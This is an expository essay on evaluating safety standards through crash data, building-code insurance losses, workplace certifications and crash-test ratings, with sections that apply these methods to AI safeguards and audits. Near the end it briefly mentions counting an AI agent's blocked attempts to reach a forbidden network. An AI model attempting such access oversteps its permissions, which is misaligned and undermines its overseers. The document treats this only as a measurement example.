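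Kahane estimated how many lives the technologies had saved by running this calculation backwards from FARS, the census of fatal crashes. If 381 belted drivers died in cars with all three devices, 510 would have died without the air bags, 879 without the belts as well, and 1,000 in 1960 cars. The 619 survivors don't appear in the census, and nobody can identify them. Kahane admits that assuming they exist is a "leap of faith", and the assumption is only as reliable as the effectiveness estimates.

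By this calculation, the technologies together saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012. Kahane included a technology only if NHTSA had found a statistically significant reduction in deaths, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce. This rule may exclude some small but real benefits and keep a few estimates that chance made too high.

Seat belts account for 329,715 of the lives saved, but only because people began to wear them. The number of lives that all the technologies saved each year rose from about 4,800 in 1984 to 11,300 in 1988, as states passed laws requiring people to buckle up. Most of the belts had been in the cars for years. A study of the rule that put them there would have found a much smaller benefit in 1983 than in 1990, although the rule's belt requirements had hardly changed.

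From 1960 to 2012, deaths per mile among people in cars and light trucks fell by 81%. Kahane credits vehicle technology with a 56% reduction, which is how much safer the average vehicle of 2012 would be than that of 1960 with the same driver, roads and medical care. Everything else together reduced the risk by 57%. Multiplying the fractions of risk that remain after each reduction, 0.44 × 0.43, gives 19% of the 1960 risk. The 57% is whatever reduction the estimate for vehicles leaves unexplained, so if that estimate is too high, the 57% is too low, and vice versa.

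The two reductions also happened at different times. Most of the improvement from other causes came between 1965 and 1975, when the baby boomers grew out of their most dangerous driving years, many interstate highways opened and the national speed limit fell to 55 mph. The first federal vehicle standards took effect in 1968, but so many older cars were still on the road that vehicle technology had reduced the risk by less than 10% by 1975. A researcher who compared national death rates in 1965 and 1975 could easily have credited the standards with a fall that was mostly due to other causes.

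### Predictions that road data overturned

Before NHTSA required the third brake light, it tested the light on taxis and telephone-company cars. These had 35% fewer rear impacts than similar cars without the light. Officials wondered whether drivers would stop noticing the light once millions of cars had it, so the agency planned to repeat its evaluation for about ten years. The measured reduction in rear impacts was 8.5% in 1987 and averaged 4.3% from 1989 to 1995.

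One would expect this pattern if drivers had become used to the light, although the evaluations couldn't observe what drivers noticed. A single study in 1987 would have estimated twice the long-term benefit. The light was still worth having, because it costs little and NHTSA estimated that it would prevent at least 58,000 injuries a year once every car and light truck had it. The light had no measurable effect on deaths, because in most fatal rear impacts the driver in front wasn't braking.

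Antilock brakes stop the wheels from locking in an emergency, so the driver can still steer. They did very well on NHTSA's test track, especially on wet surfaces, and in 1991 Congress told the agency to consider requiring them. Early studies of real crashes then found that cars with antilock brakes had more deaths from running off the road. One suspected reason was that drivers who felt the pedal vibrate let up on the brake, and safety campaigners taught them to keep pressing. In 1996 the agency indefinitely postponed a requirement.

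A larger evaluation in 2009 found that antilock brakes reduced all police-reported crashes of passenger cars by 6%. Fatal crashes fell by only an estimated 1%, and the data were consistent with anything from a 2% increase to a 4% reduction. Researchers who counted only crashes would therefore have expected the brakes to save more lives than this estimate suggests. Fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists fell by 13%, but fatal crashes in which a car ran off the road rose by 9%.

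Air bags also did less than NHTSA expected. In 1977 the agency predicted that they would reduce the risk of death by 40%, partly because they protected dummies in crash tests at 35 mph. By 1984 it had reviewed hundreds of real deaths and concluded that air bags couldn't have prevented about three-quarters of them. People had died, for example, from hitting the side of the car or being thrown out of it. The agency cut its lowest prediction to 20%, which was still higher than the 12% it later measured.

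The more serious failure was that air bags killed children. The standard included a 30 mph crash test with an unbelted dummy the size of an average man, and carmakers passed it with bags that inflated forcefully, often at 200 mph or more. A child who slid forward during braking could be only inches from the bag when it inflated. In cars with these early bags, front-seat passengers aged 12 or under had a 22% higher risk of death than in cars without them. For infants in rear-facing seats, the bags made death in a head-on crash about five and a half times as likely.

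By late 1995, NHTSA's investigators had identified 30 people killed by air bags in crashes they should have survived. The agency's statistics later implied a net increase of 172 child deaths from 1993 to 2008, and its investigators had confirmed 171 individual cases. These two very different methods gave similar estimates of the problem's size, though the match is so close partly by luck, since the net figure also subtracts any children the bags saved.

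In March 1997 the agency allowed carmakers to use a gentler test, and they soon fitted less forceful bags. From 1998 to 2003, investigators confirmed 353 child deaths per billion vehicle-years in cars with the early bags and 62 in cars with the new ones, a reduction of 83%. Adults remained about as well protected as before. The average benefit for drivers could not have revealed the harm to children. The cars with the early bags had met the standard, and its test had encouraged the design that killed children.

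### Whether the standards deserve the credit

In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that people drive less carefully when their cars are safer, an effect economists now call risk compensation. He projected earlier trends in death rates forward and compared them with the actual rates after the first federal standards took effect. He concluded that drivers' behaviour and other offsetting effects had cancelled almost all of the benefit. The standards might have saved some people inside cars but caused more pedestrian deaths and more nonfatal crashes.

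NHTSA's estimates for air bags and belts can't settle this dispute. If drivers with air bags took more risks in general, frontal crashes and control crashes would both increase, and the ratio between them would stay the same. Dividing by the control group therefore removes differences in carelessness as well as mileage. Comparing a driver with the passenger in the same car has the same limitation, because it uses only crashes that have already happened. The estimates show how well a device protects people in a crash, but not whether it makes crashes more common.

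Other evidence suggests the offset is far from complete. According to Kahane, vehicle technology halved the risk of death per mile between 1983 and 2012. If drivers had cancelled this out, the risk from all other factors would have doubled, but it fell by about a sixth. Better roads and less drunk driving could still have hidden a partial offset, and these figures leave out pedestrians.

Alma Cohen and Liran Einav tested risk compensation more directly in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), using data on belt use in every US state. They found that belts reduced total deaths, though by less than NHTSA assumed, and found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly. Risk compensation should also depend on whether drivers notice the change, as most would with their brakes but few would with an energy-absorbing steering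 column.

Kahane raises the opposite possibility, that society would have compensated for more dangerous cars. If deaths had kept rising, the public might have demanded stricter licensing or lower speed limits, and some people might have avoided driving on weekend nights. These responses could have prevented some of the 613,501 deaths without new technology.

Another objection is that carmakers often introduced a technology before any rule required it. General Motors began gluing windshields to the car's frame in 1963, seven years before a federal standard limited how much of a windshield could come loose in a crash. American cars with the same type of mounting performed almost identically before and after the standard. German carmakers, however, added plastic clips to comply, and the average share of the windshield's edge that came loose in their cars in a 30 mph frontal crash fell from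 59% to 37%.

In *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) tried to separate the benefits of rules from those of voluntary action. For each technology, they calculated the share of new cars that had it just before NHTSA proposed a rule. If the share was 30%, they counted 30% of all later installations as voluntary and attributed the rest to the rule. By this method, the rules account for 63% of the dollar value of the benefits from 1968 to 2019.

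This division overstates the rules' effect if the technology would have kept spreading without them, and understates it if carmakers had acted early because they expected a rule or if the early versions wouldn't have met it. Crash-test ratings for consumers make the rules' effect even harder to isolate. IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers, points out that carmakers have responded to both ratings and federal standards.

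NHTSA's publicity does not make this distinction. *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* credits the agency's standards with $17.3 trillion in benefits and with preventing more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019. The benefits total includes the 37% that Simons and colleagues classed as voluntary. If the deaths divide in the same way, the rules themselves prevented about 540,000.

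### Insurance losses and Florida's building code

Insurance claims are another record of harm. Axios reports that researchers use them to study newer car technology. They are especially useful for buildings, because a storm usually leaves many more damaged houses than deaths. Insurers record the date and size of each loss they pay, but their records leave out uninsured houses and damage too small to claim.

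Hurricane Andrew devastated south Florida in 1992 and exposed decades of poor construction. In response, the state adopted a strict building code that emphasised wind resistance and took full effect in 2001. In *Building for disaster*, Czajkowski, Simmons and Done (2021) tested the code using insurance records from across the state for 2001 to 2010, when seven hurricanes made landfall. Homes built to the new code suffered 53% less damage than older homes. Their owners were also less likely to file a claim, and including this effect raised the reduction to 72%.

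The owner of a house that survives a storm intact files no claim, so a study of claims alone would miss some of the code's benefit. The two figures are consistent if owners of newer homes filed about 40% fewer claims and each claim was 53% smaller. Losses would then be 0.60 × 0.47, or 28%, of their former level, a 72% reduction. The original study, *Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code* (Simmons, Czajkowski and Done, 2018), gives 72% as the upper end of its estimates and calculates that the code saves $6 in losses for each extra dollar of building costs.

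Differences in storm strength and house age make this kind of comparison difficult. If builders put most new homes in areas that the worst winds missed, the code would look more effective than it is, so an analyst has to compare homes that faced similar winds. This serves much the same purpose as the control crashes in NHTSA's method. Age is harder to account for because homes built before the code were also older when the storms came, and their roofs may have been more worn. A sudden drop in losses between homes built in 2000 and in 2002 would point to the code, while a gradual decline across decades of construction could result from wear.

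A narrower study looked at Hurricane Charley, which struck Lee County in south-west Florida in 2004. In an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the researchers examined 264 homes on the county's barrier islands, where strict coastal codes had existed since the mid-1970s. The rules changed in 1984, when the county joined the federal flood insurance programme, and again in 1991, when a line marking the most exposed land moved further inland. The researchers used the exact dates from building permits to decide which rules applied to each home, and took account of its location, age, size and price per square foot.

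The researchers' reason for suspecting that newer rules might not help resembles Peltzman's argument. Owners who have subsidised insurance, or who trust the code to protect them, may choose cheaper materials or neglect to close the shutters before a storm. The researchers conclude that their findings raise questions about the best scale for designing codes and about the unintended consequences of changing them.

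Doubts about these coastal rules don't necessarily conflict with the statewide result. The statewide study compared a strong code with the weak practices it replaced, whereas the Charley study compared newer strict rules with older strict rules. The Charley study could therefore find no benefit from the newer rules even if both sets were far better than none. It also relied on a single storm that damaged 233 of the 264 homes, which left only 31 undamaged homes for studying what prevents damage altogether.

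### What a similar study of AI would need

Researchers running a study like NHTSA's on an AI system would first need to know exactly when a safeguard changed and what else changed with it. Carmakers mostly change their designs once a year, but a developer can alter an AI system on any day, and often introduces a new safeguard along with a more capable model. NHTSA had a similar problem when it studied whether rear turn signals should be amber or red. It found 33 groups of cars whose signals had switched colour, some in each direction, and did its cleanest analysis on the 11 where only the lens colour had changed. An AI developer could create such a case deliberately by adding a safeguard to an existing model and changing nothing else for a few weeks.

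Having the old and new versions in use at the same time would also help. The Florida brake-light data came from a single year, so both sets of cars faced the same weather and traffic. A developer that updates every user overnight loses this advantage. If users choose when to switch, cautious users may switch earlier, which could bias the comparison. Giving the new version to a random half of users for a month would avoid both problems.

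The control group may be the most useful part of the method for AI, because it could make up for missing exposure data. If exposure and the share of incidents reported change by the same proportion for two kinds of incident, dividing one count by the other cancels out those changes. Suppose a developer adds a filter to stop its model from helping with computer break-ins, and the filter should not affect how often the model invents legal citations. Reports of break-ins fall from 40 to 36, while reports of invented citations rise from 200 to 300. The ratio falls from 0.20 to 0.12, so the filter's estimated effectiveness is 40%, even though nobody knows how many tasks the model ran. With counts this small, the 95% confidence interval would run from 3% to 63%.

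This calculation is sound only if people's use of the model and the reporting of harm both stay stable. The mix of frontal and side crashes changes little between one model year and the next, but the mix of AI tasks can change within months. If lawyers moved to a different product, reports of invented citations would fall and the filter would look less effective than it was. It would look more effective than it was if journalists lost interest in break-ins and reported fewer of them. People who want to break into computers can also switch to a model without the filter, which would improve the developer's figures while the total harm stayed the same.

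The study would have to count harm as well as the model's behaviour. In October 2025 OpenAI announced, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations*, that an update had reduced responses that fell short of its own guidelines by 65% to 80% in conversations about mental health. This before-and-after comparison of a real safeguard measures how often the model departed from those guidelines. To show that fewer users came to harm, OpenAI would also need to know what happened to them afterwards. NHTSA's track tests of antilock brakes also measured the intended behaviour, and the expected reduction in deaths didn't follow.

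Evaluating an AI law in this way would be harder because the law may create the only good record of incidents. California began requiring incident reports and safety frameworks at the same time, so it has no earlier reports for comparison. US vehicle standards also began before there was a good record, seven years ahead of FARS, but millions of older cars were still on the road when FARS started, and NHTSA could keep counting their crashes for years. AI developers often retire a model within a year or two, so researchers have to collect data on the old version while people are still using it.

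## Whether certificates and audit scores go with fewer injuries

Procedures are harder to study than a device like the third brake light, which does much the same thing in every car. A management-system standard might require a company to look for hazards, train its staff and audit itself, but two companies that do all of this can still run very different workplaces. Companies also choose whether to seek a certificate, so certified companies may have been safer to begin with.

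Most of the evidence on whether such standards reduce harm comes from workplace safety. OHSAS 18001, which the British standards body BSI published in 1999, was the main international standard for managing safety at work until ISO 45001 replaced it in 2018. To certify a company, an outside auditor checks that it operates the required system, but the company doesn't need a low injury rate. *The consequences of ISO 45001* (Joo and Baek, 2023) reports that more than 370,000 workplaces had an ISO 45001 certificate by 2021.

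### Separating the certificate from the company

In the invented warehouse example, certified warehouses had 3 serious injuries per million hours and the others had 4, so the certificate seemed to reduce serious injuries by 25%. Suppose a researcher also finds the rates for the year before the certified warehouses got their certificates.

| Serious injuries per million hours | Year before | Year after | Change |
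|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouses that got a certificate | 4 | 3 | −25% |
| Warehouses that never did | 5 | 4 | −20% |

The certified warehouses already had a 20% lower injury rate than the others before certification, which is the selection effect. The other warehouses then improved by 20% without a certificate, perhaps because all the warehouses were buying better forklifts. If the certified warehouses had improved at the same pace, their rate would have fallen from 4 to 3.2. It fell to 3, so the certificate's estimated effect was a reduction of about 6%. Researchers call this method difference-in-differences, because it compares the change in one group with the change in the other.

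The method assumes that both groups' injury rates would have changed by the same proportion without certificates. No data can confirm this. Each rate in the table fell by 1 injury per million hours, so a researcher who assumed equal absolute falls instead would conclude that the certificate had no effect.

Matching makes the assumption more believable. For each certified warehouse, researchers look for an uncertified one with a similar size, line of business and injury record. With many characteristics to match, they often combine them into a propensity score, the estimated probability that a workplace would get a certificate, and pair workplaces with similar scores. They can also check that injuries followed the same trend in both groups for several years before certification. But if a new manager applied for a certificate and replaced old machinery in the same month, neither method would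 separate the effect of the certificate from that of the new machinery.

### After certification

The strongest evidence for OHSAS 18001 comes from Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel's *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (2024). They linked certification records for 1995 to 2016 from some of the world's largest certification bodies to injury data that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics collects from individual workplaces. Using matching and difference-in-differences, they estimated that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20%.

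An interview on the certification company LRQA's *ISO 45001* podcast (2022) describes an earlier version of the research in more detail. Ten certification bodies supplied the names, addresses and dates for just over 1,300 certificates. The Bureau surveys nearly 230,000 workplaces a year, and private employers must respond whether or not they have a certificate. The survey reaches only a sample of workplaces, so many certified ones presumably lacked usable injury data. *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation* (BSI, 2022) reports that the analysis covered roughly 300 certified workplaces.

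The researchers also found that safer workplaces were more likely to get certificates. In the earlier version, each additional injury or illness at a workplace was associated with 21% lower odds of getting a certificate within two years. For cases serious enough to cause lost working time, the figure was 36%. A certificate can therefore help a buyer choosing between suppliers to identify safer workplaces, even if it didn't make them safer. A government deciding whether to require certificates has to rely on the 20% estimate alone.

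Both companies that publicised the research sell certification, and BSI told its customers that it could "conclusively prove" the benefits, which a matched study of volunteers can't do. Viswanathan and colleagues call their result "promising evidence" about ISO 45001, a standard they did not study.

A larger Danish study, *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024), reached a different conclusion. It compared 805 certified workplaces with 12,297 similar ones. The certified workplaces had a 14% lower risk of severe accidents two years before certification and a 15% lower risk three years after it. Dividing the two risk ratios, 0.85 by 0.86, gives a reduction of about 1%, which is indistinguishable from zero. The study also found no fall in reportable accidents overall.

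A 14% gap before certification could mean that safer workplaces are more likely to apply, or that workplaces improve while they prepare for the audit. In the second case, the standard works, but the "before" measurement is taken too late to show it. Injury data from several more years before certification would help distinguish these explanations. The Danish and American results still disagree on injuries in general, but they conflict less on the worst injuries because the American estimate for those was imprecise.

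Selection can also work in the opposite direction. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2018) analysed a survey of 5,147 Spanish firms and found that certificates were most common in dangerous industries. About 45% of the building firms had one, compared with 29% of organisations in public administration and education. Yet certified building firms reported 105 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, against 186 at other building firms. Firms in dangerous industries may feel more pressure to show that they take safety seriously, and the safer firms among them may find a certificate easier to get. This would reconcile the Spanish pattern with the American one, since the American researchers compared similar workplaces.

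The Spanish data come from a single survey, so they can't show whether firms improved after certification. Certified firms were also larger, and larger firms had fewer minor accidents per employee. Once the researchers accounted for industry and size, certification was only weakly associated with minor accidents and not clearly associated with serious ones. Certified firms had a higher average rate of fatal accidents, but deaths are so rare that a few firms may explain the difference.

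*A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001 on the occupational injury rate in Iran* (Ghahramani and Summala, 2015) used yearly records from 1999 to 2009, but covered only six companies, three of them certified. One certified company's average injury rate fell from 15.9 per 100 workers a year to 4.9. Its rate had already fallen from 20.3 to 15.9 in the three years before the year of certification, so at least part of the improvement had another cause. Rates at the other two certified companies barely changed, and an analysis of all six companies found no reliable effect of certification. The researchers also suspected that some injuries went unrecorded, perhaps deliberately and especially after certification.

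Six companies are far too few to rule out a 20% reduction. At one of them, the injury rate roughly quadrupled in one year before the company was certified. In Korea, Joo and Baek matched 652 manufacturing workplaces certified to ISO 45001 with 652 uncertified ones. The certified workplaces reported more committed managers and more worker participation. They also averaged 27% fewer injuries, but chance could explain the difference, and a one-off survey couldn't show what the workplaces were like before certification.

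Counting papers for and against certification is misleading when studies are as small as these, because a study that finds no significant effect may have had too few injuries to detect a useful effect. *Effectiveness of Occupational Safety and Health interventions*, a literature review, cites about a dozen works that support a positive effect and ten that support a neutral one.

### Fewer injuries or fewer days off

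Canadian provinces have a safety certificate called the Certificate of Recognition. In Alberta, a certified firm can save up to 20% on its workers' compensation premiums if it reduces the cost of its claims enough. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Occupational Health and Safety Management System Certification Program* (McLeod and Macpherson, 2024) matched 14,377 certified firms in Alberta with 11,338 uncertified ones. Injuries that kept people off work fell by 14% more at the certified firms. All disabling injuries, which also include those where people stayed at work on modified duties, fell by only 3% more.

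Certified firms may have made injuries less severe or become better at finding light work for injured people, according to an earlier report on the same research, *An audit-based occupational health and safety recognition program* (McLeod, Macpherson and colleagues, 2018). Moving a worker with a broken wrist from the loading bay to the office may help the worker, but it doesn't prevent the injury. In the American study, cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work fell by 24%, so a shift to lighter duties probably doesn't explain the result there.

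*Does having a certified occupational health and safety management system lead to…* (Macpherson and McLeod, 2026) studied 346 certified firms in Ontario. Injuries that led to time off work fell by 28% relative to similar firms, while injuries that didn't lead to time off were unchanged. Firms can reduce time off by giving injured workers light duties, but it is harder to explain the 20% fall in "high-impact" injuries that way alone. The reductions were all in construction, and Macpherson and McLeod warn that even in construction, certified firms may have differed from the others in ways they couldn't measure.

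A newer Ontario programme produced almost the opposite pattern. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program…* (2026) reports limited evidence of an overall benefit among 1,680 participating firms followed for four years. Injuries other than COVID-19 fell by 19% in manufacturing, but construction firms showed no apparent benefit. The programmes may suit different industries. However, dividing firms into many groups also makes it more likely that a striking result will appear by chance, so a pattern that reverses between programmes needs confirmation.

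A certificate that reduces injuries can also appear to have no benefit if the comparison firms hold other certificates that work. The Institute for Work & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* reports a benefit for oil and gas firms in British Columbia but none in Alberta. McLeod and colleagues suggest that Alberta's oil and gas firms without COR certification may have held other safety certificates, which they needed for work abroad.

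Auditors in these programmes also give each firm a score, which allows a more demanding test than comparing firms with and without a certificate. If the audit measures something relevant to safety, firms with higher scores should have fewer injuries, and in Alberta they generally did. But on the audit for firms with up to ten employees, almost half the scores were perfect, and scores had no association with injuries. McLeod and colleagues concluded that this audit may not identify safer firms.

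In British Columbia, firms that scored between 96% and 100% on the audit had clearly lower injury rates than firms that scored the minimum of 80%. Six of the audit's 14 elements, including hazard assessment, training and inspections, accounted for most of this difference, according to *Measuring the ‘COR effect’*, an article on the construction news site Link2Build. A committee revising the audit could use this to decide which questions to expand and which to test for removal. It would still have to check whether firms that improved on those six elements then had fewer injuries.

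### South Africa's stars

The longest dispute over safety scores concerns South Africa, where companies have competed for star ratings for decades. Hedlund (2014), in *The relationship between the implementation of voluntary Five-Star occupational health and safety…*, describes one of these schemes in the late 1990s. Auditors from NOSA, the country's National Occupational Safety Association, graded a workplace on about 300 components. For example, the component on stacking goods limited a stack's height to three times the shortest side of its base. The workplace's effort score was its total as a percentage of the maximum.

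The workplace also had to stay below a limit on lost-time injuries, usually counted over the previous year. Five stars required an effort score of at least 91% and no more than one lost-time injury per 200,000 hours worked, about a year's work for 100 people. Customers saw only the stars, which combined a measure of what managers did with a measure of workers' injuries.

The researchers Eisner and Leger had criticized similar ratings for mines in 1988. By Hedlund's account, they found that reported injuries had fallen at top-rated mines while death rates stayed the same. Minor injuries are much easier to leave out of records than deaths, so they suspected that competition for stars had led mines to report fewer injuries. They also found no correlation between a mine's stars and its accident rate. The Leon Commission, a public inquiry into mine safety, reported in 1995 that large disasters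 had continued at highly rated mines and found "no basis for encouraging" the adoption of such rating systems.

Hedlund objects that most mines in the 1988 data already had four or five stars. With so little variation in the grades, a correlation with injuries would be hard to detect even if the audits were good. This is a fair criticism of the statistics, but it also means the stars were little help in telling safe mines from dangerous ones.

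To avoid the reporting problem, Hedlund surveyed manufacturers that NOSA had rated between 1997 and 1999, asking about deaths and permanently disabling injuries, such as the loss of a limb. Hedlund received usable replies from 234 companies.

| Rating | Minimum effort score | Maximum lost-time injuries per 200,000 hours | Permanently disabling injuries per 10,000 workers a year | Deaths per 10,000 workers a year |
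|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 stars or fewer | 40–61% | 3–5 | 10.0 | 1.2 |
| 4 stars | 75% | 2 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| 5 stars | 91% | 1 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| NOSCAR (top award) | 95% | 1, and no deaths | 2.4 | 0 |

Hedlund concluded that the stars were a "sound although imperfect" predictor of serious injury. Four-star companies had more deaths than companies with fewer stars, and they had fewer disabling injuries than five-star companies. More importantly, the rating includes past injuries. Even if auditors had assigned the effort scores at random, companies with more stars would tend to have fewer injuries, because too many injuries would have lowered their rating. The top group's record is also partly circular, because a company needed a record free of deaths to compete for the NOSCAR award. A fairer test of the audit would compare the effort score alone with injuries in the following years.

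Together, the companies reported 107 permanently disabling injuries, compared with the 419 expected from the national manufacturing rate. They reported 29 deaths, compared with about 38 expected, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap is much larger for injuries than for deaths, which resembles the pattern that made Eisner and Leger suspicious. Hedlund suggests that the national statistics may be inaccurate or that fatal accidents may have different causes, but mistakes in the questionnaires could also have contributed.

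Some companies hid bad news from the auditors. Hedlund describes a safety officer who concealed the deaths of two contractors by letting the company's rating lapse. Auditors looked back only 365 days, so a company could skip a year and return with a clean record. A minority of the companies surveyed indicated that they could hide a sensitive safety problem from an auditor. These companies tended to admit that safety came second when they were busy, yet their star ratings weren't significantly lower than other companies'. Hedlund adds that the auditors could impose few sanctions and depended on the companies they audited for their fees.

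### Inspections by lottery

Selecting firms for inspection at random can keep their own choices from affecting the comparison. California's workplace safety inspectors choose some of the firms they visit in high-injury industries this way. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that were eligible but not chosen. After the inspections, injury rates fell by 9.4% relative to the other firms (95% confidence interval about 2% to 18%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales.

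The study was not quite a randomised experiment, because the researchers didn't have the lists from which the inspectors had drawn the firms. Instead, they matched the inspected firms with others by industry, region and other characteristics. Some of those comparison firms may also have been drawn for inspection but not visited, since inspectors had some discretion. The U.S. Department of Labor's review of the study, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, therefore rates the causal evidence as "moderate". It also notes that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections. If the state had kept the lists, the same inspections could have provided stronger evidence at almost no extra cost.

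The result is evidence about inspections, not about any particular safety rule. An inspector can find violations that managers missed, and the prospect of penalties may lead managers to fix other problems too. A voluntary auditor can withhold a certificate, but that only puts pressure on companies that want one. This may be why Hedlund, who thinks NOSA's system probably did reduce injuries, still concludes that such systems can't replace enforcement by the authorities.

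### Certificates, grades and audits for AI

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for managing AI, like an OHSAS 18001 certificate, means that a company has shown an auditor that it follows a set of procedures. Businesses that use AI can apply as well as those that develop it, so there may eventually be enough certified companies for a matched study. Researchers could, for instance, compare certified sellers of hiring software with similar uncertified sellers.

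Researchers would need certification bodies to supply each certificate's dates and the products it covers. They would also need incident reports that companies must file whether or not they hold a certificate, just as US employers must answer the Bureau of Labor Statistics' injury survey. The EU's serious incident reports could meet this need once the high-risk rules apply, if the authorities let researchers link them to certificates in confidence. Companies would have to supply the exposure data.

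Grades for AI developers have the same problems as NOSA's stars. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index that gives developers letter grades, partly for their safety frameworks. If graders mark a developer down after a well-known incident, its grade will correlate with incidents for the same reason that the stars did. Researchers can avoid this by counting only incidents that happen after grading. They also have to allow for differences in detection, since a developer that reviews its own tests, as Anthropic did, will report incidents that others miss.

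There seems to be no widely known published study comparing ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, framework grades or AI audits with later harm. The people designing AI audits have so far concentrated on what auditors can see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of the most advanced developers and places the best current practice at the first. At the second level, auditors would see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, which isn't yet feasible.

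Access has improved since January. Anthropic has given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, October 2026). They can publish findings without Anthropic's approval, although Anthropic can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each agreement has an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

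An assessor who works inside a company should be harder to deceive than a NOSA auditor who visited once a year. Better access makes an audit more accurate about the company's practices, but those practices may or may not prevent harm. Brundage and colleagues, some of whom work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, also warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. A researcher would have to compare each conclusion with incidents from the short period when it still applied, and there may be very few such incidents.

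The small number of frontier developers also makes it hard to test whether audit scores predict incidents. Suppose auditors rank five developers by score, and a researcher later ranks them by incident rate. Five developers can be ranked in 120 orders. If the scores were worthless, the two rankings would still match perfectly in 1 case out of 120, and would match except for one swapped pair of neighbours in another 4. Together these make up 4.2% of cases, so under the usual 5% threshold, any worse agreement would not count as evidence that the scores predict incidents. With four developers, only a perfect match would count. Even then, the rankings might match only because developers with better scores have more cautious customers.

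Comparisons within each developer can provide more evidence. Embedded assessors can't examine every product and internal use of AI in depth, just as California's inspectors can't visit every firm. Each quarter, they could choose some at random, keep the full list of products and uses, and compare later incidents between those they examined and those they didn't. This would measure an audit's effect on one team's work but miss any benefit that spread to the whole company, such as better decisions by its managers.

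Rare incidents would limit this design too. Suppose an audit reduces incidents by 20%, and a researcher compares audited and unaudited groups before and after the audit, with equal exposure in all four cases. By the formula used for the air bags, the 95% confidence interval would barely exclude zero effect with about 260 incidents in the audited group after the audit and 330 in each of the other three cases, or roughly 1,250 in all. That is more than three times what the AI Incident Database recorded worldwide in 2025. Developers would therefore have to count much less serious events, such as an agent's blocked attempts to reach a forbidden network, and somebody would have to show that reducing these events reduces harm.

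## Whether laboratory tests predict harm in use

Many standards rely on a test. Regulators can't wait for deaths before deciding whether a new car is safe enough, for example, so engineers crash one in a laboratory and record the forces on a dummy. The test needs validating as much as the standard does, because the cars whose early air bags killed children had passed a crash test.

Predictive validity is how well a test result predicts outcomes in real use. To measure it, researchers compare deaths or injuries involving products that did well in the test with those involving products that did badly. Confounding is a problem here too. Heavier cars protect their occupants better, and sports cars attract different drivers from minivans, so researchers adjust for the car's weight, the driver's age and sex, and exposure.

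A test can't predict much if its result changes a lot when the test is repeated. In the early 1980s, NHTSA crashed 14 nearly identical Chevrolet Citations, built one after another. The driver dummy's head injury score had a standard deviation of about a quarter of its average. With that much variation, two models tested once each could easily swap ranks if tested again. *Highway Safety*, a 1995 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, warned that such unreliable results could mislead car buyers.

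### Side-impact ratings and real deaths

IIHS, the insurers' research institute, began rating cars in side impacts in 2003. A 1,500 kg barrier with a front about as high as an SUV's or pickup's hits the driver's side at 50 km/h. Two dummies the size of small women sit in the driver's seat and the seat behind it. Engineers score the forces on each dummy's head and neck, torso, and pelvis and legs. They also check whether anything hard struck the heads and how far the crash pushed in the pillar between the front and rear doors. They combine these results into a rating of good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

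In *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*, Teoh and Lund compared the ratings with US driver deaths from 2000 to 2009. All the cars they studied had side air bags for the head and torso, so having air bags could not explain differences in death risk between cars with different ratings. They recalculated each rating without the rear dummy's results because they were studying only drivers.

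| Rating for the driver | Drivers killed in left-side crashes | Deaths per 100,000 drivers in such crashes | Deaths per million registered vehicle-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 150 | 92 | 4.35 |
| Acceptable | 44 | 136 | 6.81 |
| Marginal | 99 | 190 | 12.32 |
| Poor | 64 | 347 | 17.11 |

Drivers of good-rated cars were 73% less likely to die in a left-side crash than drivers of poor-rated cars. After Teoh and Lund adjusted for driver age and sex and vehicle type and weight, the reduction was 70%.

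Deaths per registered vehicle depend partly on how often people crash, so cautious owners or better brakes could make a car's structure look stronger than it is. Deaths per crash remove that influence, but the number of crashes is an estimate from a sample of police reports. The two measures gave similar results, which suggests that good-rated cars were safer mainly because they protected people in crashes, not because they crashed less.

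Drivers of poor-rated cars might still have had more violent crashes. Good-rated cars also had 57% fewer deaths per registered vehicle in frontal crashes, which the side test doesn't measure. Using frontal crashes as the control group, as in NHTSA's evaluations, would reduce the estimated benefit on the struck side to 26%. Teoh and Lund argue that a stronger cabin protects people in many kinds of crash. If so, frontal crashes are a poor control group and 26% is too low. Their data can't show how much of the frontal difference comes from stronger cabins.

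Teoh and Lund also considered all the parts of the rating together, and only the measure of the car's structure clearly predicted deaths. Yet IIHS's scoring system added 10 penalty points for a poor structure and 20 for a poor torso score. A committee could use such a finding to reconsider its weights, although the structure probably also affects the forces on the dummy.

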